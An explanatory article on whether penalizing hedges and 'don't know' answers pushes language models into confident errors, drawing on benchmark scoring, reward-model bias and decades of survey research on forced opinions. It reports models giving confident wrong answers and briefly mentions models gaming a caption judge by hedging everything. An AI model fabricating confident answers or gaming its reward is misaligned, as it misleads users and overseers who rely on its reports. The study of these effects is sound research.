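# Forced answers and model confidence: does penalizing hedges and "don't know" make language models confidently wrong?

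## What counts as a forced answer, and what counts as unwarranted confidence?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to answer factual questions and to sort things into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Some questions go beyond what a model has learned, and some cases fit no category well. The model can then abstain, which means declining to answer ("I don't know"), or hedge, which means giving an answer but marking it as uncertain ("I think it is X"). An answer is forced when a rule leaves the model no accepted way to abstain, or when abstaining or hedging carries a penalty that a plain answer does not.

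Such rules are common, partly because a "yes" is easier to count than a hedged answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing and so helps confident falsehoods persist. But guessing differs from guessing with too much confidence, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of the other.

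Definitions of abstention vary. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and calls a reply that declines and then answers anyway "partial abstention". A narrower definition that covers only replies with no answer is more useful for studying confidence, because a hedged answer, unlike a bare "I don't know", can still be right or wrong.

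### How training shapes a reply

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts each next word well across an enormous body of text. The text isn't labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns what plausible writing looks like. A pretrained model continues text more than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, answered in two sentences.

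Those later stages go by the name of post-training. They usually open with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as more next-word prediction, this time on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. Preference training follows. People read two candidate answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a second model that turns a piece of text into a score, so that its scores reproduce those choices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the usual statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model: if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. If the people choosing tended to dislike doubt, the scores will reflect that. (A popular shortcut,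 direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.)

The newest stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), the rule checked whether the final answer in the reply matched the known solution. Under such a rule, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer because it doesn't match the solution.

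*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released a family of models along with the data and intermediate versions from each stage of training. Releases like this let researchers test a model before and after each stage and look for the one where it started answering every question.

### Where the pressure enters

Forcing is most visible in the prompt. The instruction "Answer only yes or no" doesn't let a model express doubt, and neither does a list of options without "cannot tell". In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told twelve versions of small open models never to abstain on 1,000 short factual questions. Their accuracy ranged from 35 to 61%.

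A prompt affects one reply but doesn't change the model. Even when a prompt allows the model to abstain, it may still answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to give a date only if it knew. The prompt did not force those answers, so they must have been caused by something earlier, such as training.

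One thing that may force an answer is the grader, meaning the person, program or model that scores a reply, usually by a written rubric. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives a little. Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, because developers consider them when choosing data, methods and finished models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above the company's GPT-5-mini by accuracy, with 20.6% right compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest.

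The last place this pressure can arise is the reward model, where it can act on wording alone. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think…") to the start of answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

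Nobody had written that preference into a rubric, but some developers do write one in. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, counts words such as "possibly" and "seems". It allows a number of hedges that grows with the length of the caption, then multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one over that quota, so five excess hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value. This is meant to stop the model from gaming the judge by hedging everything, which is a reasonable aim because a caption in which every object is "perhaps" there can hardly be wrong. Penalizing excess hedging is therefore not the same as demanding certainty, though a badly set quota could have that effect.

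### Coverage, errors and stated confidence

Pressure from any of these sources may raise the number of answers, the number of wrong answers, or the confidence the model expresses. Each needs a separate measurement.

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. The error rate can be a share of all questions or only of the answered ones; *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) uses the standard term "risk" for the latter. Published accuracy figures do not always make clear which denominator they use, and the choice matters. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a model with 85% accuracy that abstains on 5% of problems behaves differently from one with the same accuracy that abstains on 40%.

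Stated confidence is the probability, or the strength of wording, that a model attaches to its answer. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same at every level, so that the probability of being correct, given a confidence of p, equals p. To get a single number, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more. This is the expected calibration error:

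ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total number of answers. A perfect score is zero. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference, a high score can mean overconfidence or underconfidence, and you have to look at the bins to tell which.

Calibration error compares a model's confidence with the accuracy of its answers, so it doesn't include abstentions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a test in which fourteen models had to report zero confidence whenever they gave no answer. The median model did so for only 35.6% of its abstentions. Some models typically reported values such as 0.95 instead, plausibly meaning that they were confident in the decision to decline. The study leaves these values out of the calibration error because there is no answer to check them against.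 Forcing a model to answer therefore adds questions, mostly hard ones, to the set used to measure its calibration.

Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and it gives each one 0% confidence. If all its answers were right and it still reported 0% confidence, its calibration error would be the worst possible.

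### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. It knows the answer to 60 and can only guess at the other 40. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May abstain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 100% |
| Must answer | about 80 | about 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

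Forcing the model to answer raised coverage from 60% to 100% and added about 20 errors. Its accuracy rose by 20 points on one measure and fell by 20 on the other. The table does not include a measure of confidence.

If the model attaches 95% confidence to every answer, it is slightly underconfident when it may abstain, because every answer it gives is right. Under the forced rule it is overconfident by 15 points, because its stated confidence stays at 95% while the added guesses lower its accuracy to 80%. The 15 points is an average. Confidence is 5 points too low on the 60 known questions and 45 points too high on the 40 guesses, so a person relying on one of those guesses faces the 45-point gap.

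If the model instead reports 100% on the questions it can answer and 50% on those where it guesses, its calibration error is zero. It still makes about 20 mistakes, but all of them are on answers it marked as 50%. So forcing a model to answer is enough to produce errors, but the model is overconfident only if its stated confidence stays high when it guesses. That could happen because the model cannot distinguish its guesses from the answers it has learned, because training favours firm wording, or because the answer format has no place for a probability.

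There is evidence that a model can be well calibrated even when it is forced to choose. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions where the only plausible responses were A, B, C and D. After pretraining, the model was well calibrated on these questions. However, the charts concern the probabilities the model assigned to the letters. Users normally never see these probabilities, and they can't infer them from a chatbot that prints only "B".

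Low calibration error is not sufficient either. A model that got 80 of 100 forced answers right and reported 80% confidence in each would also have zero calibration error, but its confidence reports wouldn't help anyone find the 20 mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes calibration from failure prediction, the ability to tell which particular answers are likely to be wrong. Failure prediction usually matters more to someone deciding whether to check a given answer.

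When real models are forced to answer, their extra answers can be right more or less than half the time. Kalai and colleagues report that when GPT-5-mini was instructed never to abstain on SimpleQA, its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. That is about 62 more answers per hundred questions, of which only about six were right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a very different result for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. With an option to abstain, it was right on 30.0% of questions, wrong on 13.4% and abstained on 56.6%. Without the option, it was right on 63.7%. About six in ten of the additional answers were correct, so when GPT-4o could abstain, it had done so on many questions it could have answered correctly.

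Both calculations give net figures, because a model may also change an answer when the prompt changes. Guessing is also easier with listed options than on open questions. Still, the figures show that the harm from forcing answers depends heavily on what the model was declining to answer. Neither set of figures shows whether the model gave the extra wrong answers with high confidence.

### Facts that a model lacks, and cases with no single right label

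A model may not know Adam Kalai's birthday, but the date exists and somebody can look it up, so an answer of "15 June" given with 30% confidence can be checked. Wen and colleagues treat this kind of uncertainty as a gap in the model's knowledge. They separate it from defects in the question itself, which may be ambiguous, incomplete, or beyond what anyone could know.

For some defective questions, the correct answer is to abstain. In one example from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a test of social prejudice described in the 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues, a Christian and a Muslim are seen running from a bombing, and the question is which of them probably planted the bomb. The passage gives no evidence either way, and the answer key lists "I don't know" as correct. Without that option, every remaining answer is an accusation without evidence. Such an answer is the second form of confident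 misclassification, in which the chosen category is unsupported rather than simply false.

In other cases, the model has plenty of information but no single label is correct. An example is a photograph of both a dog and a cat, given to a classifier that must choose "dog" or "cat". Kalai and colleagues mention this example as an edge case and exclude it from their mathematical analysis. That is sensible for a theory of errors, but it means we can learn little about such cases from their results. A rough counterpart in surveys of people is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter.

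The photograph also complicates measuring calibration. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, and here the right answer depends on who wrote the answer key. One fix is to treat confidence as a forecast of what annotators would write. If 60 of 100 annotators would write "dog", then 60% confidence in "dog" is accurate. That 60% is not the probability that the picture shows a dog, because it certainly shows one. The accurate answer would be "both", but a two-way format excludes it however well the model recognizes images.

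## What happens when people are asked about things they have no opinion on?

Survey researchers have long debated forced answers. Opinion polls usually ask people to respond to a statement by choosing from a few set replies, such as "agree" and "disagree". Most researchers assumed that the reply described a view the person already held. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse questioned this assumption, using interviews in which the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

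### Converse's coin-tossers

People's answers often changed between interviews. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, gives Converse's reasons for thinking that people had not simply changed their minds. The overall split of opinion hardly shifted, so changes in one direction would have had to almost exactly cancel those in the other. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as answers usually predicted those given two years later. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two.

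Converse proposed that some people have a fixed view and repeat it every time they are asked, while the rest have no view and pick a reply more or less at random, to oblige the interviewer or to avoid looking ignorant. He called the answers of people with no view non-attitudes.

The third interview made it possible to test this. Suppose 30 people in 100 have fixed views, evenly divided, and the other 70 toss a coin each time. Between the first two interviews, about 35 of the coin-tossers switch sides. The other 35 repeat themselves by chance, so 65 people look consistent, though only 30 of them hold a view. Everyone who switched is a coin-tosser, so their second answers should not correlate with their third. Among the 65 who look consistent, the correlation should be about 30/65, or 0.46.

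Converse ran the test on the statement that the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. From the data, the model predicted a correlation of zero for the people who had switched answers and 0.47 for the others, and the observed correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small number of people who had really changed their minds. By 1970 Converse had also made clear that random answers could be biased, since a person with no view might still lean towards "agree".

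The interviewers told people that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion, and in 1960 they asked whether the person had an opinion on each item before asking what it was. Many people with no stable view answered anyway, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

### Opinions about laws nobody had heard of

Unstable answers are indirect evidence, because a person can have good reasons for answering differently two years later. Asking people about something they cannot know gives more direct evidence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that an old story about 70% of the public giving an opinion on a nonexistent "Metallic Metals Act" was apocryphal, and they ran their own experiment. They asked a national sample about two real but very obscure bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. Smith reports that between 26 and 31% offered an opinion.

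George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area about a law the researchers had invented. The question was whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, according to the university's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short notice about press coverage of this work. A third of the people interviewed took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions".

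Both teams also tried a no-opinion filter, which explicitly offered people the chance to say they had no opinion before they took a side. The share taking a side fell from about a third to about one in ten. So roughly two-thirds of the people who would give an opinion on the plain question would decline if invited to.

Schuman and Presser called the people who move in this way "floaters". When each person hears only one version of a question, researchers can't identify individual floaters, so they estimate the share of floaters by subtracting one group's percentage of "don't know" answers from the other's. Floaters are common on familiar subjects too. According to Smith, offering "don't know" in Schuman and Presser's experiments typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In 1978 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked people to place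 themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When "don't know" wasn't offered, 4.7% said they didn't know, compared with 22.4% when it was.

*Public Opinion Without Opinions?*, a Dutch study, reports a consensus that a filter leaves about 20% of people without a recorded answer, whatever the topic. If filters only uncovered ignorance, that share should vary, since people know much more about some subjects than others. The filter itself may be part of the explanation. Hippler and Schwarz (1989) note in *No opinion filters* that people report having no opinion more often when a question offers that reply than when they have to volunteer it. In their own experiments, a strongly worded filter led people to expect difficult questions. Some of those people may have declined questions they could have answered, which is close to the objection Jon Krosnick and colleagues later made to "don't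 know" options.

### How people answered

Smith found that people who favoured an unknown bill had rarely confused it with a real one. Some seem to have picked a reply blindly rather than admit they didn't know. Many others worked out a meaning from the bill's name. Asked about the Monetary Control Act, they reasoned roughly as follows: I support measures against inflation, this is a measure against inflation, so I support it. The act was about bank regulation. Their dislike of inflation was real, and their reasoning was sound apart from the false premise, but the survey recorded support for a bill they knew nothing about.

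A British survey in 2006 found more signs of this kind of reasoning. Interviewers asked about imaginary British versions of Schuman and Presser's two bills. *Fictitious issues revisited* reports that 15% took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill. These shares are well below the American ones, probably because the British question offered "neither support nor oppose", which between a fifth and a quarter of people chose. Supporters of the monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one. Opinion on the agricultural bill was evenly split, but Labour voters were more likely to support it, which wouldn't happen if people were answering at random. Labour voters may have thought the bill sounded like help for poor countries.

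People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the imaginary bills. Those who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to, though that effect was weaker. For the agricultural bill, interest mattered more when the interviewer had asked about political interest before asking about the bill. People who had just claimed to follow politics may have felt they ought to have a view.

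On real issues it is harder to tell whether an answer reflects no opinion or an ill-informed one. Smith describes a Gallup poll from the 1970s in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, while a quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time. Of those who thought a balanced budget was very important, 65% knew the current one was unbalanced, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant. But Smith also notes that people can have an opinion without knowing the relevant facts. For example, someone who objects to minimum wages on principle can oppose an increase without knowing the current rate.

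These experiments counted answers and did not measure how sure people were. The Cincinnati notice uses the phrase "a firm opinion", but the question only let people agree or disagree, so indifferent answers and firmly held ones were recorded the same way. The results are good evidence that questions can draw out unsupported answers, but weak evidence that the people answering were overconfident.

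### Vague minds or vague questions?

Other researchers went back to Converse's interviews and blamed the questions. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, argued that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude. Christopher Achen (1975) went further, writing that the error was "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, described the choice as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions".

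On Achen's account, people have stable positions, but the wording of a question doesn't match those positions exactly. A person who wants the government to build houses but not power stations could honestly agree with Converse's statement in one interview and disagree in the next. Each answer combines the person's real position with a new error. This also explains why answers changed no more over four years than over two, so we can't use that pattern to choose between Achen's account and Converse's.

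A more useful test is whether the answers of people who switched sides fitted their other opinions. If they were answering at random, there should be no relationship. Robert Erikson checked this in 1979 with a measure of association that is zero for unrelated answers and one for a perfect match. It averaged 0.60 for consistent people and 0.29 for switchers, which is too high for pure chance. Smith replied that most of these questions had never fitted Converse's model closely. On the power and housing question alone, Smith found the average association with other domestic issues was above 0.4 for consistent people and only about 0.1 for switchers.

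Converse also expected unstable answers to come mainly from people who paid little attention to politics. Achen and Erikson found no such pattern, which counts against the idea that vague views cause unstable answers. However, Schuman and Presser found that people gave steadier answers on issues they considered important, so general interest in politics may be the wrong measure. The strict division between people with fixed views and people who answer at random seems right for one abstract question but too crude for most others.

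### Answers made on the spot

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a person normally has one coherent attitude to an issue. They proposed that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other. A question brings a few of these to mind, and the person answers by averaging them. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but anything the person has thought about recently is more likely to, including whatever the interviewer has just mentioned.

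In May, one teacher in the 1987 study strongly favoured more government spending because schools needed the money. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had reasons for both answers, so was not choosing at random, but the reasons were too different to come from a single stable position.

For the study, interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and to 360 of them again in June. Half answered each policy question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half talked about the issue before answering. Zaller and Feldman found some sign of conflicting views in roughly 75% of the people who talked first, and in 36 to 48% of those who answered first, depending on the issue.

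The remarks also correlated with the answers, at about 0.70 on average when people explained an answer they had just given and about 0.40 when they made the remarks before answering. The higher figure could partly reflect people finding reasons to fit what they had already said, although Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in recording the answers. The lower figure is safer evidence that the thoughts people had in mind were related to the side they took.

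The theory's best support comes from experiments that change the order of questions. In one from the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure rose to 73% in a second group, who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured. Presumably the earlier question made them think about fairness. Such effects are not limited to people who know little about politics, so being swayed by context doesn't prove that a person had no opinion.

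Zaller later kept the core of this model but judged that the 1992 book built on it had understated some opinions. Citizens may hold views that political leaders can't easily shape and that are hard for citizens to put into words in a survey. Someone who gives a poor answer may therefore still have an opinion.

### The same table from different answers

These accounts predict different results when people have to answer. If Converse is right, people without a view answer at random, and better wording won't help them. If Achen is right, the answers scatter around real positions, and a clearer question should reduce the scatter. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the answers lean towards whatever the wording or the previous question brought to mind, so they could lean the same way across thousands of people.

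Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about a bill. Forty have a view, and they favour the bill by 30 to 10. The other 60 have none. The result depends on what those 60 do:

| People without a view | Favour | Oppose | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decline | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| All toss a fair coin | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Two-thirds favour it because the name sounds good | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Two-thirds oppose it because an earlier question raised its cost | 50 | 50 | 50% |

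Random answers pull the result towards an even split. Answers based on a cue can push it either way. In the third row, they hide most of the distortion because 70% is close to the 75% found among people with a view. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) treat these two effects as rival predictions in their experiment on "don't know" options.

A reader who sees only "70% favour, 30% oppose" cannot tell which process produced it. Interviewing more people would narrow the margin of error, but it would not separate the 30 supporters who had a view from the 40 who liked the name. The percentage describes how the sample divided, but is easy to misread as a measure of how settled people's opinions are. One person in the 2024 experiment first said "don't know" about the estate tax, then was asked the same question without that option. This person wrote to the researchers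 that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

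## Does offering "no opinion" remove empty answers or lose real ones?

Fewer people give an opinion when a pollster offers "don't know" as an answer. The option removes noise if the people who choose it would otherwise have guessed, as Converse thought many do, but it loses information if they had opinions and chose it because it was easier. Many survey organizations leave the option out, a habit Elkjær and Wlezien trace largely to the work of the psychologist Jon Krosnick and several colleagues.

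### The easy way out

Krosnick set out the theory in 1991. To answer an attitude question properly, a person has to understand the question, search memory for anything relevant, combine it into a judgment and match the judgment to one of the replies. Krosnick argued that many people do only enough of this work to produce an acceptable reply. He called this satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon had coined for settling on something good enough instead of looking for the best.

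In the mild form of satisficing, a person goes through all the steps carelessly and takes the first reply that seems acceptable. In the strong form, the person skips the memory search and the judgment and picks an easily defended answer, such as agreeing with the statement or saying "don't know". Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when the question is hard, and less common when the person is able and motivated.

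On this account, a "don't know" needn't mean that the person has no opinion. Someone with a few scattered thoughts about defense spending could form them into an opinion if the interviewer waited for an answer, but won't bother if the question offers "no opinion" as a choice.

### Nine experiments

In 2002, Krosnick and twelve colleagues tested the idea in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, which covered nine experiments in three household surveys. In each experiment, some people heard a question with a no-opinion option and others heard it without one.

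One of the surveys was a 1989 pilot for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. On defense spending, offering a "no opinion" option raised the share of no-opinion answers from 1.7% to 12.7%. The researchers had the same people interviewed again later to see how stable their answers were. If the additional 11% would have guessed without the option, the answers collected without it should have been less stable, but they weren't.

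That could mean the extra answers were real opinions, or that there were too few guesses to notice. Suppose answers from the two interviews correlate at 0.60 among people who have a view. Adding 11% who answer at random lowers the correlation to about 0.53, and two groups of a few hundred people can easily differ by that much by chance.

The researchers therefore took the data from people who had heard the option, replaced each no-opinion reply with a random answer, and recalculated the stability. It was lower than the stability of the real answers from people who had never heard the option, so the answers that the option removed were, on the whole, more stable than random answers would have been.

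This is good evidence against random guessing, but it doesn't prove that the answers were considered opinions, because a steady reaction to a policy's name would also produce stable answers. The people who supported the Monetary Control Act because they disliked inflation would probably have supported it again a month later.

Krosnick and colleagues also found that people with little education, and people who put little effort into the interview, were more likely than others to choose the no-opinion option. Both findings fit satisficing, but they also fit ignorance, because people who know little about politics tend to have less schooling and less patience for political questions. More people also chose the option when they answered in secret, on a ballot, than when they answered aloud. Krosnick's explanation is that people make less effort when nobody holds them to account for their answers,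 but it could equally be that they find it easier to admit ignorance in secret.

People also chose "no opinion" more often on questions that came late in the interview. This is harder to explain by ignorance, because people don't lose their opinions as an interview goes on. Unless the later questions happened to be more obscure, some of those people were probably tired and avoiding the effort of answering.

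### Filters and reliability

McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, had already tested whether no-opinion filters make answers more reliable, using experiments in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Filters did not improve it for questions about self-esteem, feelings of social isolation or attitudes towards lawyers, and may have reduced it for self-esteem.

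Almost everyone has some view of their own worth, so offering "no opinion" on questions about it will remove mostly real answers. The result is weaker evidence about topics such as tax law or foreign trade.

Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg tested this more directly the same year in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* They used a Swedish survey that asked about nuclear power three times in different words. The first question explicitly let people decline to give an opinion, and 15% did. The later two did not, and only 3 or 4% failed to answer them. Most of the people who had first declined therefore later gave opinions, and Gilljam and Granberg could check whether those opinions made sense.

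They did, up to a point. Replies to the two later questions correlated at 0.82 among people who had answered the first question and at 0.41 among those who had declined it. The later replies also matched how people voted in a referendum on nuclear power in 94% of cases for the first group and 76% for the second.

Converse's model gives a rough way to interpret these numbers. If half the people who declined had views as firm as everyone else's and the other half answered at random, their correlation would be half of 0.82, or 0.41. So the filter seems to have removed real opinions and empty answers in about equal numbers. The share of real opinions would presumably be lower on a less familiar subject, because Swedes had argued about nuclear power for years and had voted on it.

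Later work on online surveys also supports asking again. *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses* describes an experiment in ten countries in which the survey prompted people to answer questions they had left blank. According to the study, the prompts could substantially reduce missing answers without making the answers worse, although some people leave a question blank because they don't know the answer.

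### Eight issues online

Krosnick's experiments used interviewers, in person or by telephone. Most polls now run online, where respondents can't volunteer "I don't know" to an interviewer. This was one reason Elkjær and Wlezien ran their experiment, in which they surveyed 4,810 Americans from an online panel in late 2022. The sample matched the adult population on age, sex and ethnicity but was not randomly drawn from it.

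The researchers asked each person whether they supported or opposed policies on eight issues: abortion, border security, capital gains tax, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, transgender military service and vaccine mandates. Half of the people, chosen at random, also saw "don't know" below the other two replies. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that they could skip any question.

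When people could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, they left only 10 of 19,240 unanswered, or 0.05%. With the option, they declined to answer 2,868 times, or 15%, so being allowed to skip is evidently no substitute for a visible "don't know" option. In the mainly telephone polls that the political scientist Martin Gilens collected for a 2012 book, the median share of "don't know" was about 4%, so people seem to feel more pressure to answer on an online form without the option than with an interviewer.

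People chose "no opinion" most often on taxes, with 38.5% choosing it on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains. On the other six issues, about 6 to 13% did.

The effect on the results depends on the denominator. As a share of everyone questioned, average support for the more popular side fell from 67.3% to 58.8% when the option was offered. On three issues, the more popular side lost its majority. For example, most people wanted to abolish the estate tax when the option was absent, but "don't know" was the most common reply when it was offered.

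Among people who took a side, the balance of opinion barely changed. Across the eight issues, the average shift was one percentage point towards an even split, the direction Elkjær and Wlezien had predicted from random guessing. That shift could easily be chance. The largest shift was three points, on vaccine mandates. On the two taxes, where "don't know" was most popular, opinion overall moved slightly away from an even split.

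Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* describes a similar pattern in the United States, on a question about confidence in Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor. The share expressing confidence differed by 11 points between the versions with and without "don't know". But the option drew people about equally from the two milder answers, "some confidence" and "not too much confidence".

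### The poorly informed

An average can hide large effects on a minority. Elkjær and Wlezien asked all respondents five factual questions about politics, and 18% got none or one right. Without a "don't know" option, this group split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With the option, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it, a difference of ten points. Their answers also shifted by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on infrastructure. The answers of people who got four or five questions right hardly changed on any of these issues.

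On capital gains, border security and vaccines, the poorly informed did not move in the predicted direction. Testing eight issues across several groups will produce a few significant differences by luck, but the poorly informed showed significant differences on three of the eight, when chance alone would usually produce one or none. The researchers had also registered the prediction before collecting the data.

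Even so, random guessing doesn't fully explain the ten-point rise. About 56% of poorly informed people chose "don't know" on the estate tax when it was offered. If all of them had guessed at random without that option, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to about 45%, not to almost 50%. The gap may be sampling error, which is large in so small a group. Or something in the question may have led people without a view to lean towards keeping the tax, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would suggest.

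These shifts also affect comparisons between groups. On infrastructure and abortion, the format determined whether poorly informed people appeared more or less supportive than well-informed ones. Political knowledge is correlated with income and education, so a survey without a "don't know" option can show a gap between rich and poor that comes partly from guessing.

### Surer answers, or fewer unsure people?

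After each opinion, the survey asked how sure the person felt, on a four-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". People who took a side despite being offered "don't know" were surer than people who were not offered it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.07 on the minimum wage and 0.6 on the estate tax.

Elkjær and Wlezien take this as a sign that the option helps to reveal true preferences. But the option may not have made anyone surer. People who felt unsure could choose "don't know", and the survey then didn't ask how confident they were. Leaving them out raises average confidence even if everyone else is only as sure as they would have been without the option.

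In their estate tax figures, the departure of unsure people could explain the whole difference in how sure the two groups were. People who took a side although they could have declined averaged 3.39, while people who were not given that option averaged 3.0, or "fairly sure". Suppose that 61.5% of the second group would have taken a side anyway and were as sure as the first group. The other 38.5%, who would have said "don't know", must then have averaged about 2.4, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure".

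For the average to be 2.4, some of these people must have said that they were fairly or extremely sure. Without the "no opinion" option, the survey apparently recorded some confident opinions from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. We can't tell whether their confidence was misplaced, because an opinion on the estate tax can't be marked right or wrong. Some of them may also have had a view all along and would have declined to give it only to save effort.

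Questions that draw more "don't know" responses also tend to get less confident answers from everyone else. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, examined 161 questions from surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The share of people saying "don't know" explained about half of the variation in the average confidence of those who answered. A survey that removes the option loses this sign of doubt and has no substitute unless it asks about confidence separately.

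### Questions with a right answer

With factual questions, unlike opinion questions, researchers can check whether the withheld answers would have been correct. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that offering "don't know" in surveys about politics hides knowledge, because cautious people choose it while bolder people who know no more guess and are sometimes right. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions without that option, as in school tests.

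In *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (2011), Robert Luskin and John Bullock used two national survey experiments to test the effect of discouraging "don't know" replies. They found that the reply mostly reflects a real lack of knowledge. According to *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a blog post on the study, discouraging the reply raised scores only slightly on open questions, and the gain on multiple-choice questions was spurious because some guesses are right by luck.

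In a British experiment, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008, *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*) asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were no better than chance. By contrast, when GPT-4o could no longer abstain, it got most of its extra answers right.

Melissa Miller and Shannon Orr recommended the opposite. They compared web surveys that encouraged "don't know", discouraged it or left it out, and found that scores were highest when it was left out. Lucky guesses also raise scores, so this isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. Their better argument is that when everyone has to guess, people no longer gain marks by being more willing to guess, so the ranking may be fairer even though the scores are too high.

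People can learn to choose "don't know" even when they know the answer, though. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, reproduced Luskin and Bullock's result on two online platforms but not on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Some people there who chose "don't know" did know the answer. Brown and Pope attribute this to the platform's quality checks, which train workers to avoid mistakes. Some language models also overuse an "unknown" option, so how much a "don't know" reveals depends on the habits of the person or model giving it.

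Shen, Sood and Weitzel, in *Measurement gap*, cite a 2018 analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure". About half of the questions had only two possible answers, so a person who guessed had an even chance of answering correctly. The analysts who scored the polls counted every correct answer as knowledge, even if the person wasn't confident in it.

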